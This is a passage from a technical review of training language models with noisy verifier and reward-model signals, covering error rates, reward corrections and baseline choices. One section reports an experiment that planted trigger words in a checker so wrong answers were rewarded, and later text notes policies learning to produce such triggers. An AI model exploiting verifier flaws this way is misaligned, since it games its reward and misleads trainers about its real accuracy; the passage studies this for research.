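El Mansouri and colleagues, in contrast, proved that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. Their model includes a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting policy, which the basic model of Rad and colleagues omits. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on β. For the verifier above and a policy that starts at p = 0.2, their formula gives a final accuracy of 0.45 with noise and 0.68 without it when β = 1.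 When β = 0.1, both figures exceed 0.999. The two results are therefore compatible, and the drop should be small when the penalty is weak and the run is long.

Experiments fit the theory only loosely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, compares two runs by Rad and colleagues, both with κ = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. The signal factor is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but reward variance might. At p = 0.2, rates of ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.6 give a reward variance of 0.13, while swapping the two rates gives 0.22.

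A result by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also report, is harder to reconcile with the theory. Reversing all rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by less than four points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although κ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

The derivations also assume that errors are independent within a group, which they often are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among verifier failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though part of this correlation may reflect the prompt's difficulty. For example, a verifier that cannot parse a problem's answer format may reject every response to it. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

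Correlated errors can do less damage than independent ones. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues that the survey describes, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. Reversing only one gives a wrong response an advantage of 0.875, which GRPO raises to 2.6 when it divides by the standard deviation.

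### Shifts and rescalings that cancel

Suppose a trainer replaces each reward r with a·r + d, where a is positive and both numbers are the same for all responses to a prompt. The group mean changes in the same way, so subtracting it cancels d and leaves each reward's difference from the mean multiplied by a. The shift d cancels even if it differs between prompts, so a bonus for attempting hard problems, for instance, has no effect on the update.

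With mean subtraction alone, the factor a remains and gives the prompt more or less weight. In GRPO's original form it disappears as well, because the group standard deviation is also a times what it was. (The match is not quite exact, since implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

This affects an obvious remedy for verifier errors. If the error rates are known, the corrected reward (r − ρ₊)/κ has an expected value of exactly r*. For the verifier above, it turns 1 into 1.73 and 0 into −0.09. Suppose that the verifier accepts two of eight responses:

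| | Accepted | Rejected | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Corrected rewards | 1.73 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Cai and colleagues point out that dividing corrected rewards by the current group's standard deviation cancels the correction, so they skip that division. Without it, the correction multiplies the whole update by 1/κ. This restores the gradient's average size, which matters relative to a drift penalty, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor and does not reduce the number of samples needed.

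Dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel κ, because κ shrinks the difference between the average rewards of right and wrong responses, while each individual reward is still 0 or 1. Rad and colleagues show that after the division the expected advantages of right and wrong responses differ by κ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. In the example this difference is 0.55/0.367 = 1.5, compared with 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a perfect verifier.

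### Noisy rewards in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers studied both remedies, averaging and correction, before language models drew attention to them. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained an extra neural network to predict the reward. They used its predictions in place of the sampled rewards when updating the value function, which supplies the baseline in PPO. In the simplest case, the prediction is the mean of N past rewards for the same state and action, which has 1/N the variance of a single reward.

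On four simulated robot tasks with zero-mean Gaussian noise added to the reward, the method beat the better of two PPO variants by an average of 29% at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 176% at 0.4. Without added noise, it was 8% worse. Other experiments replaced some rewards with zeros or with random values between −1 and 1. Under all three kinds of noise, the expected reward equals the true reward or a positive multiple of it, so averaging is enough to recover the right ranking of actions.

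These gains are far larger than the 1/G result would suggest, but the setting differs. A robot collects rewards at every step, and the value function carries errors from later steps back to earlier ones. The robot also keeps returning to similar situations, so the predictor can average over them, whereas a language model almost never writes the same long response twice.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) deals with noise that does not average to zero. It describes the scorer by a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each observed reward given each true reward, and inverts the matrix to obtain unbiased rewards. For two reward levels, this gives the correction (r − ρ₊)/κ. The paper proves that learning with corrected rewards needs at most on the order of 1/κ² times as many samples as learning with true ones. For κ = 0.55 that factor is 3.3,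 compared with the 2.8 calculated for the verifier example.

The correction had large effects in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In CartPole, a program balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls, up to 200 points. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, the standard algorithm DQN scored 17.2 with the noisy rewards and 185.8 with corrected ones. They also tried averaging the rewards without correcting them, following Romoff and colleagues, but this generally failed to reach the best policy.

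The reason is probably the shift in reward. If 70% of rewards become −1, the average reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and a program that maximises its total does best by letting the pole fall as soon as possible. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes which policy is best because the program controls how long the episode lasts. In a language-model group with one score per response, the baseline would remove that constant, so the CartPole gains are weak evidence that correcting a verifier would help there.

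### Errors tied to features of the response

Neither averaging nor a better baseline removes feature-linked error. REINFORCE increases the scorer's expected output, so the bias E[f S] pushes the policy toward responses with a higher f. In the four-response example, the policy would learn to write longer answers. Sampling more responses only makes the estimate of this biased gradient more precise. For verifiers, Cai and colleagues express the bias as a covariance between the verdict and the score function among equally correct responses.

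Suppose the earlier verifier, with V = 0.16, also accepts any response containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of responses. V rises to about 0.17. A response with the phrase earns an average advantage of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, while a correct response without it earns 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43, because the verifier rejects 40% of correct responses. Per sample, training reinforces the phrase about twice as strongly as a correct answer. The overall false-positive rate hardly changes, so the problem barely shows in κ.

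Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test of this by Egashira and colleagues, who planted such triggers in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This is consistent with how the advantage is calculated, since such a trigger earns an average reward of 0.5 and its advantage turns negative once the policy's average reward exceeds that.

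## What errors verifiers and reward models make, and correcting for known rates

To compute κ, a trainer must know how often the verifier accepts wrong responses and how often it rejects right ones. Measuring these rates requires responses already known to be right or wrong, for example because a person or a stricter program checked them, or because someone made them by deliberately corrupting a right answer.

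### Measured error rates

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Cai and colleagues describe a checker that expects the fraction 448/15625 and rejects the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are right, but that the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. The share of right answers they reject, ρ₋, is therefore between 0.07 and 0.14. On general-science questions, ρ₋ is between 0.42 and 0.65.

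Checkers' error rates depend heavily on configuration. Xin, also in the survey, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and passed them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. One configuration also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Published error rates often use different denominators. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Calculating ρ₋, the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, also requires knowing how many correct responses it accepted. If the checker had accepted 40% of all responses, all of them correct, ρ₋ would be 0.37. If it had accepted 80%, again all correct, ρ₋ would be 0.09.

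The same problem affects Cai and colleagues' count of verifier errors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Dividing the second verifier's errors by 500 gives rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, which understate how unreliable it was. If 300 of the answers were wrong, ρ₊ would be 168/300 = 0.56 and ρ₋ would be 81/200 = 0.41, leaving a κ of about 0.04. No other split between right and wrong answers gives a noticeably higher κ, so this verifier's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness.

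Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. In a study by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi describe, the original tests of the MBPP benchmark accepted 15.3% of the samples that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended suite made mistakes too. Reference answers can also be wrong. The survey gives error rates of 11% for the reference solutions of HumanEval, another programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels of PRM800K, a dataset of graded mathematical reasoning steps.

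El Mansouri and colleagues counted the misjudgements of three learned reward models after converting their continuous scores to 0 or 1 with a threshold. For the test, they took correct answers and corrupted half of them by changing numbers or inserting bugs.

| Reward model | Task | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 |
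| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming (APPS) | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 |

Open-ended tasks often have no right answer to check against, so error rates have to be inferred from disagreement. The labelers who trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each label would be wrong about 16% of the time, because two labels would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The true error rate could be lower, because some disagreements reflect differences in taste, or higher, because labelers can make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues, also in the survey, tested 18 judge models on the harder half of a set of disputed grading criteria. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. κ equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so it ranged from 0.11 to 0.70.

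All these figures come from fixed sets of responses, but a policy's responses change during training. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier without access to reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so ρ₊ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of right responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a single pair of error rates would describe it poorly on both.

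### Training on rewards with planted errors

Several teams have deliberately corrupted rewards and compared the result with a clean run. The runs below all have a positive average κ, so in theory they should learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

| Study | Policy and benchmark | Planted errors | Average κ | Clean score | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Every reward reversed on 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.85 | 72.02 |
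| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Independent flips, ρ₊ = 0.3, ρ₋ = 0.4 | 0.3 | 74.33 | 62.21 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Same | 0.3 | 65.69 | 50.18 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Same | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Same | 0.3 | 52.24 | 24.87 |

The run with the lowest κ lost less than four points, while runs with a higher κ lost between 0.2 and 27 points. When Lv and colleagues reversed half the questions, which makes κ zero, the policy learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

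Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the idea that training tolerates wrong labels. They found clean labels in a dataset that others had described as 100% noisy. After re-verifying the data, they trained a model on labels confirmed to be wrong, and it scored 8–10% lower across mathematics benchmarks than a model trained on clean data. Algorithms modified to resist noise did no better than basic GRPO. In Text2SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

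Gupta and Joshi add that the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers. These needed checking, because 16.4% of the answers presumed wrong were right. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Why the results differ

Reversing all the rewards for a question adds less noise than flipping the rewards of individual responses at the same rate. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Clean rewards have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and reversing all of them leaves the variance unchanged. Flipping each reward independently with probability 0.4 raises the expected reward to 0.42 and the variance to 0.24. If whole questions are also reversed with probability 0.4, both kinds of error reduce the average signal to a fifth of its clean strength, but independent flips also make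 the variance 2.7 times as large. At a success rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25 in every case, so this difference disappears.

Part of the drop in score may also come from the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, with a drift penalty and no clipping of probability ratios. A fixed budget turns slow learning into a lower final score, and a drift penalty lowers it further. According to Gupta and Joshi, the score of the uncorrected noisy run rose by about 6 points in a short test that restored clipping.

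Wrong reference answers differ from other errors because they make κ negative for some questions. When the stored answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so ρ₋ = 1 and κ = −ρ₊. If the policy never produces the stored answer, ρ₊ is 0, every response earns 0, and the question has no effect. If the policy gives the stored answer in 30% of its wrong responses, κ is −0.3 and training reinforces that mistake.

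The survey includes an example of the harmless case, in which Zuo and colleagues used the policy's most common answer to each question as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong response rarely matched a wrong label.

When all labels are the model's own mistakes, κ is negative on every question, and the single-prompt theory predicts that accuracy on those questions will fall toward zero. A loss of 9.8 points on other problems is small by comparison. Training probably also taught the policy things that help regardless of the labels, such as answering in the expected format and choosing its most likely answer more often. Consistent with this, the survey reports that pass@k fell below that of the untrained model for k greater than 1, which suggests that the policy's answers had become less varied.

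The choice of model may also exaggerate robustness to reward noise. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. By Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. One possible reason for Qwen's gains is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. If a model improves on an old benchmark despite noisy rewards, that is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught it anything.

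Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors usually just delay learning, and fixed errors that the policy cannot trigger do limited damage. For instance, Zhang's weak test suites raised training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed. The worst outcomes, including collapse, occur when the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a false positive, and they can occur even when the error rate is low at first.

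### The backward correction

If errors depend only on whether a response is right, the observed reward averages ρ₊ + κr*. Solving for r* gives the corrected reward mentioned earlier, known as the backward correction:

r̂ = (r − ρ₊)/κ

The corrected reward r̂ has the clean reward r* as its average, so the policy gradient computed from r̂ is an unbiased estimate of the clean gradient. The correction takes its name from supervised learning with noisy labels, where the equivalent step inverts the process that corrupted the labels.

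Subtracting a constant does not change variance and dividing by κ multiplies it by 1/κ². For AceMath-7B-RM that factor is 2.9, and for RM-Mistral-7B it is 18. The corrected variance has two parts:

Var(r̂) = p(1 − p) + [p ρ₋(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − p) ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)]/κ²

The first term is the variance of the intended reward, and the second comes from the verifier's unpredictable errors.

If a correction uses the same two rates for every prompt, its only effect after the group mean is subtracted is to multiply the advantages by 1/κ. This is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/κ and lowering the weight of the drift penalty from β to κβ. An optimiser such as Adam normalises the size of gradients, which largely cancels the change in learning rate and leaves mainly the weaker penalty. Separate rates for different kinds of prompt could make the correction more useful by restoring the balance between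 them, but El Mansouri and colleagues left this for future work.

An error in the estimated rates has a similarly limited effect. With an estimate κ̂ in place of κ, the expected gradient is κ/κ̂ times the clean one, so only its length changes. Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with true rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Underestimating the rates did little harm, but overestimating them, which makes κ̂ too small and the updates too large, lowered accuracy.

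### Where the correction has to enter

The correction methods replace group normalisation's division by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the corrections. Gupta and Joshi give the same reason but describe the corrections, less exactly, as coming after group normalisation. For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues subtract the leave-one-out mean of the corrected rewards, then either leave the result unscaled or divide it by a fixed or slowly changing number.

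El Mansouri and colleagues offer two versions. One follows Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation under a perfect verifier. They compute this estimate by taking the variance of the group's corrected rewards, subtracting the error term in the formula above (with the group's mean corrected reward in place of p), and taking the square root.

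In the earlier example, where two of eight responses were accepted, this estimate is 0.57, while the standard deviation of the corrected rewards is 0.79. The advantage of an accepted response rises from 1.73 to 2.41, and that of a rejected response falls from −0.58 to −0.80. The estimated variance can be negative in small groups, so the method replaces negative values with a small positive number.

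### The forward correction

The backward correction needs both error rates and divides by a number that may be close to zero. Cai and colleagues therefore proposed a forward correction that needs only ρ₋. It multiplies the score function of an accepted response by ρ₋ and that of a rejected one by ρ₋ − 1. Writing w for this weight, its average for a right response is

(1 − ρ₋)ρ₋ + ρ₋(ρ₋ − 1) = 0

and for a wrong response it is

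ρ₊ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊)(ρ₋ − 1) = −κ

On average, then, right responses contribute nothing to the update, and wrong responses contribute a term that makes them less likely. Because the score function averages zero over all responses, making wrong responses less likely is the same as making right ones more likely. The expected update is therefore κ∇J, where ∇J is the clean gradient.

Both weights can be written as w = r − (1 − ρ₋), so the forward correction is ordinary REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 1 − ρ₋, the expected observed reward of a policy that always answers correctly. On-policy, any other constant baseline would give the same expected gradient, so the expected update points in the right direction even if ρ₋ is unknown. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant has no effect in this idealised setting and attribute the correction's practical effect to clipping, the drift penalty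 and finite batches.

The forward correction's baseline, 1 − ρ₋, is never below V and can be far above it. For the strict verifier of the previous section (ρ₊ = 0.05, ρ₋ = 0.40) at p = 0.2, V is 0.16 and the forward baseline is 0.60. The mean squared advantage is then 0.134 + 0.44² = 0.33, about twice the 0.15 of a leave-one-out baseline with eight responses. At p = 0.9 the forward baseline is close to V, and its mean squared advantage is slightly lower than the leave-one-out baseline's, at 0.25 against 0.28. The forward correction avoids dividing by κ, but for a given signal strength it is noisier on hard problems than subtracting the mean of the other rewards.

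The forward correction also treats uniform groups differently from a group mean. When the verifier rejects all eight responses, the group mean gives each an advantage of 0, while the forward correction gives each −0.60. Such updates average out over many samples, but in the short run they lower the probability of the responses the policy just sampled. This resembles the effect Chung and colleagues saw with high baselines in bandit experiments, and it might help exploration.

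### Estimating the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data as a calibration set. For GSM8K, this gave 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers. They proved that the estimate of κ is within a relative error δ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − η, if the set contains at least

2 log(4/η) / (δ²κ²)

answers of each kind. For AceMath-7B-RM, 747 of each guarantee an error below 18.4% with 95% confidence. The guarantee is cautious, and an ordinary standard-error calculation gives about 6%.

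The choice of wrong answers used to measure ρ₊ matters more than their number. The measured rate applies only to correct solutions with an altered number, and these errors may be easier or harder to catch than the policy's own mistakes. Calibrating on labelled responses from the policy would avoid this problem, but new responses would have to be labelled as the policy changes.

Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₋ during training by sending a random 10% of the responses that the rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a small language-model verifier. The number of rejections TinyV overturns, divided by 0.1, estimates the total number of false negatives. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,024 responses and rejects 724, and TinyV overturns 20 of the 72 it checks. The estimate is 200 false negatives, so ρ₋ is 200/(200 + 300) = 0.40. They then smooth the estimates of ρ₋ with a running average. The full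 training run for one model used 8,255 TinyV calls.

The calculation assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. Errors by TinyV matter most when the policy is usually wrong. If a checker correctly accepts 100 of 1,000 responses and correctly rejects the other 900, but TinyV wrongly overturns 10% of those rejections (90), the estimate of ρ₋ is 90/(100 + 90) = 0.47, although the true value is 0. According to the survey, TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

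### Reported gains

With off-the-shelf reward models, the Dr. GRPO version of noise-corrected training gave the following accuracies.

| Policy | Reward model | Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 63.98 | 68.50 |
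| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 9.01 | 10.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 8.55 | 8.68 |

The correction also helped in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons with planted noise, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reason for the gains is less clear. At ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.15, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 60.11 to 70.55, well above the clean run's 65.69. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But at these rates it only multiplies advantages by 1.25, and lowering the drift penalty by a fifth with uncorrected rewards should have much the same effect. Running that control would show whether the method corrects for noise or compensates for a penalty that was too strong.

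Their GRPO experiments unintentionally measure run-to-run variation. In one arm, they corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by their own argument leaves the advantages unchanged. Yet this arm's accuracy differed from the uncorrected arm's by −3.65 points with one reward model and +0.76 with the other. The full method gained 2.65 and 2.81 points, so neither gain is convincing alone.

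Cai and colleagues compared rewards from a rule-based checker with two uses of appeals. The table shows pass@1 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before RL | Rule-based rewards | Rules plus appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
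| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On pass@8, it did better for two models and worse for the other two.

The gaps between corrected and uncorrected training were much larger when noise was added deliberately. In one experiment, ρ₊ was 0.2 and ρ₋ was either 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the format of the response. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6 after uncorrected training, lower than before training, compared with 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction. In another test, uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9, and both corrections prevented the drop.

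Unbiased rewards alone cannot explain such differences. With fixed error rates, the backward correction only rescales the advantages. This changes their balance with the drift penalty, but the penalty's weight was 0.001, so the change should hardly matter. However, the corrected runs also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, and the forward runs replaced the group mean. No run made these changes with uncorrected rewards, so the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of the correction.

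### Where the corrections fail

Neither correction can compensate for wrong reference answers. Such errors make κ negative on some questions and positive on others, but correcting with a single estimated κ multiplies every question's gradient by the same positive number. The forward correction only shifts the baseline, so it cannot reverse the gradient on a mislabelled question either. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments even when given the true noise rates. Only rechecking the labels worked in those experiments.

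False positives that the policy can learn to trigger pose a similar problem, because responses with the trigger have a far higher false-positive rate than the average used in the correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against such errors.

Improving the verifier is the main alternative, and its reported gains are similar in size. Xu and colleagues gained 2.6 to 2.8 points by sending every rejected response to TinyV, which increased the time per training step by 6%. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by combining rules with a model-based verifier, which increased training time by 25.7%. However, a more accurate verifier does not always help much. xVerify classifies answers far better than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

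## Estimating the baseline from the current batch

The most direct way to estimate V, the expected observed reward for a prompt, is to average the rewards the trainer just collected. This needs no second network and always reflects the current policy, but an average of four or eight rewards is a rough estimate. Trainers can also include rewards from other prompts, replace the mean with a median, or rescale the advantages afterwards. These choices affect how far a single scoring error can move the policy.

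### Four simple baselines

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines that use only current rewards. GRPO subtracts the group mean, and RLOO subtracts the leave-one-out mean. ReMax generates one extra response greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and subtracts its reward. REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, which covers many prompts.

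In the table, σ² is the variance of the observed reward among responses to one prompt, s is the variance of V between prompts, and N is the number of responses in the batch. The expected gradients don't include any division by a standard deviation.

| Baseline | What it averages | Expected gradient | Mean squared error as an estimate of V | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | All G rewards for the prompt | (1 − 1/G) ∇J | σ²/G | At least two responses per prompt |
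| Leave-one-out mean | The other G − 1 rewards | ∇J | σ²/(G − 1) | At least two responses per prompt |
| Greedy response | One reward | ∇J | (greedy reward − V)² | One extra response to generate and score |
| Batch mean | All N rewards | (1 − 1/N) ∇J | About s | None; one response per prompt is enough |

The group mean appears more accurate than the leave-one-out mean because it averages one more reward, but that extra reward belongs to the response under evaluation. If b is the leave-one-out mean, the group mean equals r/G + (G − 1)b/G, and therefore

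r − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) (r − b)

For every response in a group of size G, the advantage under the group mean is (G − 1)/G times the advantage under the leave-one-out mean. With two correct responses out of eight, a correct one has an advantage of 0.75 under the group mean and 0.857 under the leave-one-out mean, a ratio of 7/8. If all groups are the same size, switching between the two baselines rescales the gradient by a constant, much like changing the learning rate, and this rescaling has little effect with an optimiser such as Adam. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

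Using the greedy response's reward as the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because that reward does not depend on the sampled response, but it is a poor estimate of V for many prompts. When rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline can only be 0 or 1. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, its squared error is 0.09 if the greedy response is wrong and 0.49 if it is right, compared with an expected 0.07 for a leave-one-out mean from four responses. On a problem solved 5% of the time, the greedy response is probably wrong, in which case the squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the leave-one-out mean. The greedy baseline therefore works best when the policy nearly always gets the same result.

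The batch mean has little sampling error but ignores differences between prompts. If a reward model scores responses on some topics too high, a group mean removes that bias from the advantages, whereas a batch mean removes only its average over the batch. However, a batch mean needs only one response per prompt, so the same number of responses can cover four or eight times as many prompts. Hu and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a Llama-3-8B model with a learned reward model. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6 with four responses per prompt, and ReMax scored 45.1. These differences are small and come from a single benchmark, but they don't suggest that a per-prompt baseline is essential for this kind of training.

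### Shrinking toward the batch mean

A trainer can also blend the leave-one-out mean with the batch mean. The idea comes from a result that Charles Stein published in 1956. When someone estimates three or more means at once from normally distributed measurements, moving every estimate toward a common value can lower the total squared error. Rewards are not normally distributed, so *Shrinking the Variance* derives a version that needs only their variances:

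b = (1 − λ) × (leave-one-out mean) + λ × (mean reward of the other prompts)

Let v = σ²/(G − 1) be the error variance of the leave-one-out mean. If the mean over other prompts had no sampling error, the squared error of the blend would be (1 − λ)²v + λ²s. This is smallest at λ = v/(v + s). Allowing for the finite number of prompts, n, adds one factor:

λ = ((n − 1)/n) · v/(v + s)

The weight on the batch mean rises when the group's own average is noisy and falls when prompts differ widely in difficulty.

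The blend leaves the expected gradient unchanged because no part of it depends on the response under evaluation. The prompt's own average omits that response's reward, the batch average omits the whole prompt, and the method estimates λ only from the other prompts. The trainer can therefore accept some bias in the estimate of V to reduce variance.

Suppose rewards have a variance of 0.15 within prompts and 0.10 between prompts, and the batch has 64 prompts with four responses each. Then v = 0.15/3 = 0.05 and λ = (63/64) × 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33.

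| Baseline | Squared error of the baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other prompts | 0.102 | 0.252 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Shrinkage, λ = 0.33 | 0.034 | 0.184 |
| V itself | 0 | 0.150 |

Shrinkage reduces the baseline's error by a third but reduces the variance per response by only about 8%, because most of that variance comes from the response's own reward.

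Reward noise makes shrinkage more useful. The variances in the example fit rewards of 0 and 1 with an average success rate of 50%. If the strict verifier from earlier sections (ρ₊ = 0.05, ρ₋ = 0.40) scores the same responses, it shrinks the differences between prompts, and the between-prompt variance falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Its unpredictable errors raise the within-prompt variance to 0.19. The best λ is then 0.67, and shrinkage lowers the variance per response by 17%. This assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on every prompt. If the rates differed, V would vary more between prompts and shrinkage would help less.

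In practice, the trainer has to estimate v and s. *Shrinking the Variance* estimates s from the spread of the group means, which includes their sampling noise, and v from the error of a four-response mean instead of a three-response one. In the first example, these choices give λ ≈ 0.21 and reduce the baseline's error by 29% instead of 33%, which is a small loss.

In *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025) use a similar baseline to train a policy that schedules the steps of an image generator. They subtract the sampling noise from the between-prompt variance, but they measure within-prompt variance around the leave-one-out means, which overstates that variance by a factor of 16/9 for groups of four. In the example, their formulas would give λ ≈ 0.56 and reduce the baseline's error by only 17%.

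### How much shrinkage helps

*Shrinking the Variance* tests the baseline's accuracy directly. For saved copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, it estimates V from 128 responses per question and the true gradient from 256, then checks how close estimates from small batches come to these values. A separate experiment trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with six different baselines and averages the final accuracy over five random seeds.

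| | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in baseline error, relative to leave-one-out | 39.4% | 25.1% | 13.4% |
| Reduction in squared gradient error, relative to leave-one-out | 12.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy with shrinkage | 55.22 | 57.33 | 58.93 |
| GSM8K accuracy with the best of the other five baselines | 54.82 | 56.47 | 58.31 |

The gradient result for four responses is close to the 8% in the worked example. The accuracy gains are under one point, which is plausible for an improvement equivalent to using about 9% more responses.

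The gains in larger experiments are harder to explain this way. With 64 questions per batch and four responses per question, shrinkage raised pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math models by 2.3% to 5.5% relative to RLOO. On logic puzzles, the gains were 4.8% to 15.2%. With rewards from a learned reward model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard-v0.1 rose from 55.3% to 56.7%.

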